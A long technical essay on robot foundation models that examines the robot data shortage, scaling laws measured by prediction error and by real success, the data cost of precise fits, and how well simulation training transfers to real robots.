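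The answer probably also depends on what the robot has to do. A robot can reach Generalist's target of 99% success after about an hour of data on a new task without being able to recognise a celebrity or understand an unusual request, because it learns what to do from that data. A household robot that takes spoken orders would need far more of the knowledge RT-2 got from the web. Developers training its model from scratch would have to collect that knowledge again or add web data later, and adding web data would make the model much more like a VLA.

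### Where the comparison with text breaks down

Generalist still assumes that robot control will improve with scale as language models did, and it reports scaling laws for its own models. But moving an arm differs from producing text in important ways.

Robot movements are continuous, so errors in imitating them can grow faster than errors in imitating text. Movements also have to happen on time, whereas a chatbot can take a minute to answer. A mug knocked off a 90-centimetre counter hits the floor in 0.43 seconds. The largest RT-2 model made one to three decisions a second, so it would have had time for one or two at best. Newer policies are much faster, but agents that reason in words still struggle to act in time. On 54 tasks with moving objects or opponents, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 when the simulation paused for it to think and 17 when the simulation kept running. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from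 10 to 4. Without the pauses, nearly all the agents' attempts relied on a program, and most of those programs controlled the robot without waiting for the agent.

A robot's mistakes also change what it sees next. A chatbot's do too, to some extent, but it can correct a wrong sentence by writing another. A robot that knocks over a bottle has to pick it up, and the bottle may have spilled. Wang and colleagues' experiment with restarts gives some idea of how much this matters.

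The largest difference is in the data. Nie and colleagues point out that developers trained language models on text, code and web pages that people had already written for other purposes. Nothing similar exists for robots, so somebody has to run a robot or a simulator to record what the robot sensed, which commands its motors received and what happened next. Physical conditions also multiply, with ten object positions, ten materials and ten camera angles making a thousand combinations. Online video covers many of these, but it contains no motor commands.

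The evidence is therefore strong that knowledge of objects, instructions and plans carries over from the web to robots. Nobody has shown the same for force, timing or contact. The closest evidence is another result from Lin and colleagues, who fine-tuned their best policy on three long, delicate tasks, such as packing a bag and putting away a wine glass, with 200 demonstrations each. It completed 90.2% of the work on average. The policies without the extra data did worse, mostly because they weren't precise enough for steps like fitting a cap onto a bottle. But the added precision could easily have come from the 1,150 hours of recordings from other robots that the best policy had also trained on, rather than from web data.

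A simulated football match in Wang and colleagues' test suggests that chatbots can also contribute by setting up a robot's training. The language-model agents had to control two humanoids joint by joint against an opponent. When they wrote the walking movements by hand, they won none of 20 matches. In another 20, they had a graphics processor and reinforcement learning software, and they trained a control policy in 17. They won four of the 20, all with trained policies. The language models had learned enough from text to set up the training, but the robots still had to learn to walk by trial and error.

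## Can the shortage of robot data be overcome?

In August 2025, Goldberg estimated that one person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings he knew of contained about one year of data. If people kept collecting at that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot with as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

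### The 100,000-year gap

For the conversion, Goldberg cites a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. He doesn't show the arithmetic, but a rough version is easy to reproduce. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens of text, with three-quarters of a word per token. Somebody who read 240 words a minute and never slept would need

15 × 10¹² × 0.75 ÷ 240 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁰ minutes

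or about 89,000 years. Images would add to this.

The weak point in Goldberg's estimate is its use of reading speed, which has no connection with how much a network learns from a page. An hour of reading at this speed covers about 19,000 tokens. An hour of recordings from a two-armed robot, with 14 joint and gripper positions logged fifty times a second, contains 2.5 million numbers, excluding video. If Goldberg had compared tokens with position readings instead of comparing hours, his gap would have been about 130 times smaller. That comparison would overstate the amount of information in the robot data, though, because most of the readings are nearly the same as the ones just before them. There is no obviously correct way to convert between text and movement, so the 100,000 years could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

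The gap has also shrunk since 2025, though how much depends on what counts as robot data. A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours.

| Collection | Hours | Years, day and night | 100,000 years is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation for GR00T 2 | 23,500 | 2.7 | 37,000 times |
| Ambi's package-sorting robots | 250,000 | 29 | 3,500 times |
| Wearable devices for GEN-1 | 500,000 | 57 | 1,750 times |
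| Egocentric video for DYNA-2 | 1,000,000 | 114 | 880 times |

Goldberg asked for video combined with a robot's own motion commands, and only the first two rows qualify. Generalist says that GEN-1's pretraining data contains no robot data at all. People recorded it with "data hands", which the news report *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes as wearable pincers. DYNA-2 is a world action model that Dyna Robotics announced in August 2026, and it learned from first-person video of people. (The company equates its million hours with 170 years because it counts only waking hours.)

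It is hard to predict how fast the rest of the gap will close. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data, with more than 10,000 new hours arriving every week. GEN-1's total five months later fits that rate. At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would need about 1,700 years to reach 877 million hours. If its total doubled every year instead, it would need eleven years. The cost would probably not be prohibitive. Paying people $10 an hour to wear a recording device for 877 million hours would cost about $9 billion, plus equipment and storage, and it might cost less to have people wear one during a job they already do.

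Robot datasets may not need to be as large as text datasets. Much of a VLM's training text is about subjects such as law, history or chemistry, which robots don't need to learn from physical experience, and web data can already teach them about objects and instructions. People become dexterous within twenty years, although they start with an evolved brain and a good sense of touch. A pretrained model also needs very little data to learn a new task. Generalist's GEN-1 used about an hour of robot data for each of its published results, and GEN-1.5 sometimes needs only seconds.

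However, robots may need more than parity, because their recordings are repetitive and dropping a glass is a worse mistake than choosing the wrong word. Counting hours can't settle how much data is enough, because that depends on what the recordings contain and how much robots improve as more are added.

### What each source records

Developers can record robots, people using robot-like tools, or people using their bare hands, or they can generate data in simulation. *Physical AI* finds that the cheaper the source, the less its data resembles data from the robot that will use it.

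| Source | Cost | Scale so far | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | About $20,000 for a two-armed system, and an operator for every hour | Tens of thousands of hours | Motor commands and their results on a real robot | Usually touch, and most places outside a laboratory |
| Handheld and wearable grippers | A few hundred dollars each | Over 500,000 hours | The gripper's path and a close view of the object | The arm's joints, and usually force |
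| Exoskeletons and gloves | About $600 for one two-armed rig | Much smaller | Movements of arm or finger joints | Most force, and any fit to a differently shaped hand |
| Egocentric video | A head camera or glasses | Over 1 million hours | Hands, objects and surroundings | Motor commands and force |
| Internet video | Nothing to record | About 35,000 years on YouTube | A vast range of activities | Motor commands, force and reliable 3D motion |
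| Robots at work | Customers pay for the work | About 250,000 hours at Ambi | Commands, results and real failures | Everything outside the job |

Teleoperation is slow even with many people. Fifty people at 13 institutions spent a year collecting the 76,000 recordings in the public dataset DROID. The equipment also affects the movements, because operators work with a slight delay and little sense of force. Each operator also has habits that the policy will copy. Other devices are faster. People using an exoskeleton called AirExo-2 finished a task in 5.7 seconds on average, compared with 17.3 seconds by teleoperation.

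Handheld grippers like UMI made the first very large collections of robot data possible, but each clip also needs a description of what happens in it. The robotics team at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi cut over 100,000 hours of recordings from such grippers into equal segments and had a vision-language model caption them, which took about two weeks.

Recording people as they work with their bare hands is an even faster way to collect data. In the EgoMimic study, an hour of first-person recording produced about 1,400 demonstrations, compared with 135 from an hour of teleoperation. Adding an hour of the human data also improved the robot's policy more than adding an hour of robot data. Other robots may benefit less, because the team built this one to resemble a person and used the same sensors to record human and robot demonstrations.

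Open-HumanWAM, the project by Ma and colleagues, provides a broader comparison. They trained models on equal amounts of human or robot recordings, fine-tuned them all on the same simulated robot, and tested them on 50 tasks. From 500 hours upwards, the human video gave better results. With unfamiliar backgrounds, models trained on 1,000 hours of human video succeeded 48.2% of the time, compared with 45.6% for those trained on 5,000 hours of robot data. *HumanScale* (2026) had already found an advantage for human video, though it measured prediction error rather than success. An hour of human video usually shows more places and more activity than an hour of teleoperation, which probably explains much of the advantage. Ma and colleagues used only the head camera from the robot recordings, so the robot data may be more useful than their test suggests.

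YouTube alone would take developers a third of the way to Goldberg's target. He doubts that it will help much until software can recover the precise 3D motion of fingers and objects from a flat picture, which he doesn't expect in the foreseeable future. But pretraining seems to work with less precise motion. About 41,000 of the 50,000 hours in Open-HumanWAM's dataset are first-person videos from the internet, with wrist positions that software estimated from the picture. Ma and colleagues started with about 104,000 hours from all their sources and dropped clips in which the hands were out of view, the estimated motion jumped or little was happening.

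The motion labels do matter. In a separate test on 1,000 hours of video with tracked hands, Ma and colleagues trained one model to predict only the video and another to also predict the hand motion in about half of it. With unfamiliar backgrounds, the first model succeeded on 13.0% of attempts and the second on 34.8%. Raw video with no hand motion would therefore be much less useful per hour, at least for this kind of model.

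Robots at work are the only source in the table that shows real failures on the job. Somebody has to label those failures unless the robot can tell whether it succeeded. A miss is easy to detect in grasping, because the gripper closes completely. Early projects let robots practise grasping by themselves and recorded more than 800,000 attempts in one case and 580,000 in another. A robot that folds a sweater has no equally simple check, so its data takes more work to use.

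### How a power law works

For language models, error tends to fall with data according to a power law, which means that multiplying the data by a given factor always cuts the error by the same percentage. For a failure rate F and an amount of data D, the law is

F(D) = F₀ (D/D₀)^(−α)

where F₀ is the failure rate at some starting amount D₀. The exponent α sets how quickly more data helps.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) shows how this works, because Xiaomi's team measured success on real robots as well as prediction error. Because computing power was limited, they used only about 20,000 of their 100,000 hours of data for these tests. They pretrained the same 5-billion-parameter network on different shares of that data and gave every version the same further training on robots. Then they tested each version on four chores, including storing shoes and tidying a sofa, with rooms and objects that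 weren't in the training data.

| Pretraining data | Success | Failure | Failure according to a power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 74% | |
| 2,500 hours | 53% | 47% | 47% (starting point) |
| 10,000 hours | 69% | 31% | 31% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% | 25% | 25% |

To find the exponent, compare the first and last amounts of data. Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours the data grows eightfold and failures fall from 47% to 25%, so

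α = ln(47/25) / ln 8 ≈ 0.304

Each doubling of the data multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−0.304), or 0.81. The formula then predicts the result at 10,000 hours correctly.

A 25% failure rate is still far too high for a household robot. To reach 1%, the data would have to grow by a factor of 25^(1/0.304), or about 40,000, to 800 million hours. By coincidence, that is close to Goldberg's 100,000 years. The figure is not a reliable estimate, because three data points cannot support such a long extrapolation. An exponent of 0.35 would give 200 million hours, and 0.25 would give 8 billion.

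This calculation applies to a robot that has to work in an unfamiliar house without further training. More hours of the same kind of data are unlikely to make that robot reliable any time soon. The shortage matters much less if the owner can record an hour or so of the actual job. Xiaomi's full model averaged 75% on four harder tasks that were absent from its earlier training, such as refilling a printer, after it was trained on less than ten hours of data per task. π0.5 averaged 40% with the same data. Each average comes from 40 attempts.

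### Prediction error and real success

Many claims about robot scaling laws are based on prediction error. Developers test a network on recordings it hasn't trained on and measure how far its predicted movement is from what the person or robot did next.

Most of the GEN-0 results are of this kind. Generalist found that prediction error after fine-tuning fell as a power law in the amount of pretraining data. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, which Generalist calls ossification, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. Xiaomi's three models, all with more than 2 billion parameters, showed no ossification. Increasing model size from about 3 billion to 10 billion parameters raised the success rate from 61% to 79%, although the amount of data affected prediction error more than model size did.

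Generalist also ran blind tests on real robots, where evaluators did not know which model was running. Models with only 5.6 hours of data on the tasks themselves succeeded more often when they had more pretraining data. But the best results, up to 99% in some cases, came from models with more than 550 hours of task data. The GEN-0 results therefore support the claim that pretraining helps, but they do not show that it can replace task data.

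Prediction error can give a misleading impression of progress. According to the website gmagazine, the error of DYNA-2 follows

L(D) = 0.0691 D^(−0.018)

With an exponent this small, going from 1,000 hours to a million cuts the error by only 12%. Yet *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, from the newsletter topicqueue, reports that the model's overall score on 14 tasks rose from 20% to 53% over the same range, after some further training on robots. Its success rate at turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and was 90% at a million. Such changes probably don't show up in the average error because most of a movement is easy to predict, while success depends on a few moments, such as the key entering the lock.

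The two measures can also rank policies differently. *Physical AI* cites a study in which the version of a policy with the lowest prediction error did significantly worse at the task than the most successful version. But in *EgoScale* (2026), which used up to about 20,000 hours of egocentric video, lower error was associated with better performance on a real robot. Prediction error is therefore useful for comparing models trained in the same way, but a customer can't tell from it how often the robot will work.

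In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained LingBot-VLA on 3,000 to 20,000 hours of teleoperated recordings from nine kinds of two-armed robot and measured its success on real tasks directly. Success on 25 tasks rose throughout that range, with no sign of levelling off. On the full set of 100 tasks, however, the best version succeeded only 16.9% of the time, after training on 130 demonstrations of each task. π0.5 reached 13.0%. The tasks are deliberately difficult, and on many of them no model in the comparison succeeded.

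*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) did a similar test with egocentric human video, adding up to 7,831 hours of it while keeping the robot data and the number of training steps fixed. Success on four real tasks rose with each increase in video.

The most careful trials come from Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The researchers pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and ran 1,800 trials on real robots. The evaluators didn't know which policy they were testing, and the order was shuffled. An overlay on the camera image helped the evaluators put every object back in the same place. Each policy attempted each task 50 times, while ten attempts are common elsewhere.

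Pretraining clearly reduced the need for new data. In simulation, pretrained policies needed less than 30% as many demonstrations to match policies trained from scratch. On a real robot setting a breakfast table, a pretrained policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations beat one trained from scratch on all of them. Without fine-tuning, though, the general policy did worse on real robots in ordinary conditions than policies trained for a single task. The team later found an error in how it had scaled the training data, which may have contributed. Performance improved steadily as Toyota increased the amount of pretraining data, but Toyota measured how much of each task a simulated robot completed, because full successes were too rare to compare.

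### Fifty thousand hours of human video

Ma and colleagues trained models on 100 to 50,000 hours of egocentric human video, the widest range of any open study, then fine-tuned each model on 50 demonstrations of each simulated task. Human video made almost no difference when the test conditions matched the demonstrations, with success rates staying between 87% and 89%, but it improved success when the conditions changed.

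| Conditions in the test | No human video | 100 hours | 5,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New backgrounds and table surfaces | 29.2% | 49.1% | 62.4% | 73.2% |
| New backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height | 7.7% | 21.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% |

Physical robots showed the same pattern. With a new tablecloth or new lighting, a model trained without human video succeeded once in 40 attempts, and one trained with 50,000 hours of it succeeded 27 times.

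Ma and colleagues fit these results with a straight line, SR = a + b log₁₀ H, where SR is the success rate and H is the number of hours. In the hardest conditions, success rises by about eight percentage points each time the hours grow tenfold. At that rate, getting from 42.9% to 90% would take almost six more tenfold increases, or about 44 billion hours, which is fifty times Goldberg's 100,000 years. The line must also eventually flatten, because success can't exceed 100%.

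Such a forecast assumes that developers change nothing else, but in practice they do. Ma and colleagues used the same 50,000 hours but added wrist cameras, a round of training on human video that included wrist views, and longer fine-tuning. Success on essentially the same test rose to 68.9%. A later version that was also trained on robot recordings and received pictures of the goal reached 84.6%. These changes raised the success rate far more than the line predicts for another tenfold increase in video, so extrapolations from any one training method are probably too pessimistic.

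### New scenes and repeated ones

Hours of recordings are also a poor measure of robot data because the recordings overlap so much. If a robot folds the same towel a thousand times on one table, all thousand recordings contain little more information than the first fifty. *Physical AI* compares this with repeated text. Language models gain rapidly less from passages they have already seen about four times, and much of a robot dataset behaves like repeated text. On one simulated benchmark, a method for choosing the most useful demonstrations matched the best published results with less than a third of the data.

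Collecting data in more varied scenes helps more than repeating demonstrations in the same ones. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, a study that used handheld grippers, found that success in new places rose roughly as a power law with the number of places and objects in the training data. Extra demonstrations in a place already covered soon stopped helping. Using this result, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time on two tasks in places it had never seen. Each policy did only one task, so this doesn't show that a general model would need as little data.

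Ma and colleagues tested variety separately from volume by building two series of datasets that ended in the same 5,000 hours. In one series, the smaller datasets covered fewer tasks, with only 62 in the first 100 hours. In the other, even the 100-hour dataset covered all 2,288 tasks. The fitted lines imply that, in tests with unfamiliar backgrounds, the success rate at 100 hours was roughly eight points higher with all the tasks than with 62. The narrower series would need several hundred more hours of data to match that gain.

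Generalist agrees that quality and variety matter more than volume. Its published evidence is weaker than the claim, because it compares eight datasets by collection method without giving their sizes. Two kinds of data from the same supplier gave nearly equal prediction errors on tests of dexterity, but combining them raised the error by about 3%. Adding data therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, although the combination did better on a second measure.

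The 100,000-year data gap therefore seems easier to close than its size suggests, though the existing collections also seem less useful. A household robot would probably learn more from a much smaller collection recorded in thousands of homes than from Ambi's quarter of a million hours of package handling.

### The data cost of precision

Variety helps a robot cope with new places, but it doesn't necessarily help it fit one part into another. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulation in *The Curse of Precision*. One task was to push a square peg into a square hole. They varied the clearance from 10 millimetres down to 4, trained policies on different numbers of demonstrations, and measured success.

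At each clearance, failures fell roughly as a power law as the amount of data grew, but the exponent was smaller for tighter fits. With 10 millimetres of clearance, the exponent was 0.72, so doubling the data removed 39% of the failures. With 4 millimetres, it was 0.19, so doubling the data removed only 12%.

For a fixed success rate, Xu and colleagues estimate the number of demonstrations N with

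log N = m/(P − c) + n

where m, n and c are fitted constants. As the clearance P approaches the limit c, the fraction grows without bound and so does the data. For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres, and for a 50% success rate m was 8.59. With natural logarithms, tightening the clearance from 7 millimetres to 6 multiplies the necessary data by 1.7. The next millimetre multiplies it by 2.4, and the one after that by 7. Going from 4 millimetres to 3, which is beyond the range they tested, would take 3,000 times as much. Real assembly work often has clearances well below a millimetre.

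The limit depends on the whole system, so engineers can change it. Without a wrist camera, it rose to 3.85 millimetres, and with better demonstrations it fell to 1.27 millimetres. The original demonstrations came from a program that made small corrections at the edge of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time with 5 millimetres of clearance. Another program pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time. Xu and colleagues kept its successful attempts, and policies learned better from them because the first program's corrections had made it unclear what to do when the peg was at the hole.

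Network size mattered too. In another task, rolling a ball to a distant target, more data made no consistent difference until the network was larger. This resembles the ossification Generalist saw in its smallest models, so a flat curve doesn't always mean that more data can't help.

Xu and colleagues studied only imitation and haven't yet tested the law on physical robots. The law might not apply to a robot that practises by trial and error, or to one that can feel the edge of the hole. A factory that needs tight fits would probably do better to buy a better sensor or fifty cleaner demonstrations than another 100,000 hours of data from people working in kitchens.

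## Does training in simulation carry over to real robots?

Developers can also generate robot data in simulation, which costs far less per hour than recording robots or people. For an early version of GR00T, NVIDIA produced 780,000 simulated trajectories in 11 hours, which *Physical AI* equates to about 6,500 hours of human demonstration. A simulated robot can drop a mug a thousand times without breaking anything, and developers can rewind to just before a drop and try something else.

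However, a policy trained this way learns the simulator's physics, including its mistakes. It usually performs worse on a real robot, a loss roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. Goldberg wrote in 2025 that simulated data works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but simulation is "notoriously unreliable for robot manipulation".

### What a physics engine computes

The part of a simulator that works out how things move is the physics engine. It divides time into short steps. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, simulates a cheap six-motor arm at 240 steps a second, which gives eight steps for each command from the policy. In each step, the engine adds up the forces F on an object of mass m and updates its velocity v and position x:

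v_new = v + (F/m) Δt
x_new = x + v_new Δt

When a simulated robot lets go of a cup, the cup falls 0.17 millimetres in the first time step. The equations for an arm are longer, because moving one joint exerts forces on the others, but they are just as well understood.

Contact is harder because the engine doesn't know the force in advance. It first checks which shapes are touching. For each pair, the gap d between them and the force f with which they push each other apart must satisfy

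d ≥ 0, f ≥ 0, d × f = 0

so the two objects are either separate, with no force between them, or touching. Friction can then resist sliding with a force of up to μf, where μ is the friction coefficient. If a finger pushes a cup that stands on a table against a wall, all the contacts affect each other and the engine has to solve for them together.

The force also jumps when surfaces meet. The table exerts no force on a 300-gram cup moving at one metre a second until the cup lands. If the engine stops the cup within one step of 1/240 of a second, the average force is 0.3 × 1 × 240 = 72 newtons, about 25 times the cup's weight. The real force depends on how the cup and table bend during the impact, which may last less than one step.

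MuJoCo, a widely used engine, simplifies the calculation by treating contacts as slightly soft and letting objects overlap a little. This can describe a rubber fingertip better than a perfectly rigid model. But it can also let a peg slide into a hole where a real peg would jam. Reinforcement learning makes such errors worse because it rewards policies that exploit them. *Physical AI* recommends replaying some of the successful attempts with shorter time steps and discarding any behaviour that stops working.

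### Half a millimetre and a glass of water

Goldberg says that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Simple arithmetic shows how. Two fingers that each press with force N can hold up a weight of at most 2μN, so to hold a glass of mass m they need

N ≥ mg/2μ

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. With 300 grams of glass and water and a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press with 2.9 newtons. Suppose it takes 5 newtons to squash a rubber fingertip by a millimetre, and the policy has learned in simulation to close the gripper until each fingertip is squashed by 0.8 millimetres. That gives 4 newtons, which is enough. If the real glass is half a millimetre narrower on each side, the fingertips are squashed by only 0.3 millimetres and press with 1.5 newtons. Friction then supports about half the weight, and the glass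 falls.

The simulated video would look right in either case. Goldberg says friction also depends on microscopic surface variations, which are extremely hard to measure.

### Measuring the real robot

The obvious remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI sent the same commands to a real hand and a simulated one and compared how the joints moved. In the real fingers, the joint nearer the palm bent before the one at the tip, but in the simulated fingers both moved by roughly equal amounts. The team added a tendon and pulleys to the simulated fingers, then adjusted the simulator's parameters until the joint positions matched as closely as possible. Policies trained in the improved simulator performed significantly better.

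This takes robot time and well-chosen experiments. Slow movements reveal little about how quickly the motors respond, and a grasp that never slips reveals little about friction. Tuning also can't add a mechanism that the simulator lacks. Someone has to discover the mechanism before anyone can measure it. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that opens a kitchen drawer easily in simulation but stalls on the real one because it has a soft-close damper that nobody modelled.

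### Domain randomisation

Because measurements always leave some error, developers also train the policy in many simulated worlds with different physics. This is domain randomisation, and its objective is

max_θ E_{ξ∼p} [ J(π_θ; ξ) ]

Here ξ is a set of physical parameters drawn at random from a distribution p, and J is the average score that the policy π_θ gets in a world with those parameters. Training adjusts θ to maximize the average of J over all the worlds.

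Suppose a cup weighs either 300 or 500 grams and has a friction coefficient of either 0.4 or 0.6, with all four combinations equally likely. The robot scores 1 if it holds the cup and 0 if it doesn't.

| Mass | Friction coefficient | Force needed from each finger |
|---|---|---|
| 300 g | 0.6 | 2.5 N |
| 300 g | 0.4 | 3.7 N |
| 500 g | 0.6 | 4.1 N |
| 500 g | 0.4 | 6.1 N |

A policy trained only in the first world could learn to press with just over 2.5 newtons, which would average 0.25 across the four worlds. Pressing with 4.2 newtons averages 0.75, and pressing with 6.2 newtons averages 1, so training in all four moves the policy towards the firmest grip.

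A firm grip isn't always safe, though. If the 300-gram cup is made of paper and collapses above 5 newtons, a grip of 6.2 newtons crushes it in half the simulated worlds. The best fixed grip is then 4.2 newtons, and the robot drops the heavy, slippery cup. Besides requiring extra computation, randomisation produces a compromise policy that has to work across all the simulated conditions, and if the ranges are too wide, the policy becomes very cautious.

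Training in moderately varied simulations can still work much better than training in a single accurate copy. In one experiment that *Physical AI* describes, policies trained in a set of varied imitations of a real scene succeeded 90% of the time in that scene, compared with 25% for policies trained in one faithful copy.

### Adaptation and mixed data

The robot in the cup example could do better by working out which cup it is holding. An adaptive policy receives recent sensor readings and commands as well as the current ones. It could start with 4.2 newtons and press harder only if the cup began to slip, which would work for all four cups. Developers often train such a policy to imitate a "teacher" policy that is given the true mass and friction, much as Yang and colleagues trained a camera-only policy to imitate one with touch sensing.

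The simulated practice has to include changes such as a cup starting to slip or a load being added partway through a task, or the policy won't learn to respond to them. The robot also needs a sensor that can detect the slip and enough time to react before the cup falls.

Developers can also mix simulated and real demonstrations during training and minimise

L = w L_sim + (1 − w) L_real

where w sets how much the simulated data counts. According to *Physical AI*, one study with an arm and a humanoid found that adding simulated data improved real performance by an average of 38%, and it still helped with 400 real demonstrations. Another study, in which a robot pushed an object across a table, found that simulated data multiplied success by two to seven when real data was scarce. The gains levelled off unless the real data grew too. Better physics helped more than better pictures. The obvious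 cost is that somebody still has to collect real demonstrations, which simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

### OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand

Akkaya and colleagues combined most of these remedies, though they trained the hand entirely on simulated data. They began with narrow ranges for the physical parameters and widened each range once the policy performed well enough within it. The policy also had a memory, so it could adapt. By 2019 it had accumulated 13,000 years of simulated experience with one toy, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. That is about an eighth of Goldberg's 100,000 years.

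Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy only had to make the hand turn them without dropping the cube. Three cameras tracked the cube's position and a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips. The team also put sensors in a cube to measure the angle of each face to within about five degrees.

In the ten trials that *Physical AI* describes, the hand solved the cube six times when it needed 15 face rotations, and twice when it needed 26, the hardest case. If every rotation was equally likely to succeed, the hand completed each one about 94 to 97% of the time. That is impressive for a five-fingered hand that had never practised in the real world, but it isn't enough to solve cubes reliably when one drop ends the attempt. The hand also coped with wearing a leather glove and with having fingers tied together, which suggests that the adaptation worked.

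OpenAI decided to close its robotics team in October 2020. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) reported the closure the following July, after co-founder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast. Zaremba said that a lack of data had held the work back, and that the team had once expected to go very far with "self-generated data and reinforcement learning". He had come to think that pretraining provided "IQ points" 100 times more cheaply, but he still believed in the team's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued. The closure is therefore stronger evidence about OpenAI's other opportunities than about whether simulation works. The method did take a lot of effort, though. After more than two years of work, the robot hand still usually failed on the hardest cubes.

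### Why walking transfers better

Simulation has been far more successful for walking. *Physical AI* reports that walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on real robots without further training. Faster training helped. NVIDIA's Isaac Gym, released in 2021, runs the physics and the training on the same graphics processor. *Isaac Lab* (2025), the paper on its successor, credits Isaac Gym with cutting training times from days to hours. Within a year of its release, researchers could train a four-legged robot to walk in minutes.

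Walking is also easier to simulate than handling objects. Most of what moves is the robot's own body, which engineers can measure once, while a household robot keeps encountering new objects. A foot touches the ground in a few places, and rigid-body physics is usually accurate enough to model that contact. Errors also matter less. If a step pushes sideways with a fifth of the force that presses the foot down, the foot won't slip as long as the friction coefficient is above 0.2, so the step still works if the simulator assumes 0.8 and the real value is 0.5. If the foot lands two centimetres off target, the robot can correct its balance with the next step, but a plug two millimetres off target won't go into its socket.

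Acrobatic movements leave less room for error, but measurements from the real robot can help. In a method called ASAP, developers run a simulation-trained policy on a real humanoid and record how it moves. They then train a network to correct each action inside the simulator so that the simulated robot moves like the real one, and train the policy again in the corrected simulator. On agile whole-body movements, ASAP was more accurate than domain randomisation or tuning the simulator's parameters. It works partly because the motors are the main source of error, and the robot can record what they do. For a robot hand handling an object, developers would also need to record what the object does.

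### Gears and cables in Newton

Newton, an open-source engine that NVIDIA founded with Google DeepMind and Disney Research, tries to reduce errors in simulating contact. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* describes the main changes. Many simulators replace a complicated part with simpler shapes, which can fill in the hole of a connector. Newton can instead use the exact shape from the design files, stored as a grid of distances to the nearest surface. It can also spread the pressure over the patch where two objects meet instead of calculating it at separate points. A patch resists twisting, which a single point can't do, so the simulated robot can hold a part off-centre as a real one can.

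Newton models a cable as a chain of short segments with a set thickness and resistance to stretching and bending. One solver moves the cable and another moves the robot. They exchange forces, and the cable's pull reaches the robot one simulation step late. Someone still has to measure the real cable's stiffness, and the simulation company Lightwheel does this for parts that Samsung uses.

Isaac Lab 3.0, the November 2026 version of NVIDIA's training software, works with the Newton physics engine. Docca reports that, on a test of handling objects by vision, it ran training up to 2.5 times as fast as version 2.3 did with an older engine. Docca also lists aligning gears and connecting cables among the tasks that researchers now teach in simulation. Skild AI is training policies to insert connectors and boards into computer racks. Samsung plans to generate data for fitting a refrigerator's water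 hose. MicroAGI has further trained GR00T 2 in simulation to swap Ethernet cables with a real arm.

Simulation could help most with jobs that involve tight fits, because they need so many demonstrations, but errors in simulated contact also matter most in these jobs. NVIDIA's account of the Newton physics engine gives no success rates on real robots. It shows that companies think the engine is accurate enough to try, but it doesn't yet show that the engine is accurate enough for this work.

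### Scenes that software builds

Every simulation also needs a scene, and building one by hand is slow. Language-model agents can now do some of this work. *Physical AI* describes a project in which GPT-6 Astra turned video of a robot's workspace into a simulated scene, then wrote control programs and tested them there. Its programs succeeded in simulation on 10 of 18 tasks, and 8 of those 10 programs also worked on the real robot arms.

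Results are less encouraging on Video2World, a test in which agents reconstruct a scene and its task from a video. The best of nine agents produced a working version 25.5% of the time, compared with 58.8% for reconstructions that people helped with. GPT-6 Astra managed only 10.7%, although it recovered the objects' shapes better than any other agent. A scene can therefore look right but be useless for practice, for example if a cabinet door's hinge is in the wrong place. Agents also have to guess weight and friction from appearance. Their guesses are good enough to keep the furniture standing, but probably not to teach a robot how hard to grip.

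### The same policy in simulation and on a robot

Hickok measured the gap between simulated and real performance. He fine-tuned four policies on simulated demonstrations only, and added a language-model agent that uses one of them for grasping. He then tested all five on the same 45 arrangements of objects in simulation and on a real arm, in a room that was not in the training data.

*SimFoundry* (2026) and *X2Real* (2026) went in the other direction and ran policies trained on real robots in simulation.

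| Policy and task | Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Galaxea 0.5, tabletop tasks | Simulated demonstrations | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5, same tasks | Simulated demonstrations | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7, same tasks | Simulated demonstrations | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5, same tasks | Simulated demonstrations | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2, same tasks | Simulated demonstrations | 24% | 16% |
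| π0.5, stacking dishes | Real data | 64% | 100% |
| π0, stacking dishes | Real data | 34% | 100% |
| π0.5, storing a marker | Real data | 20% | 60% |
| Placing glasses on a shelf | Real data | 0% | 70% |

(The first five rows come from Hickok, the next three from *SimFoundry* and the last from *X2Real*.)

Moving a policy from simulation to the real world, or the reverse, lowers its performance. In Hickok's experiment the drop was 9 to 31 percentage points. Because the drop occurs in both directions, it is misleading to say simply that simulators are too easy.

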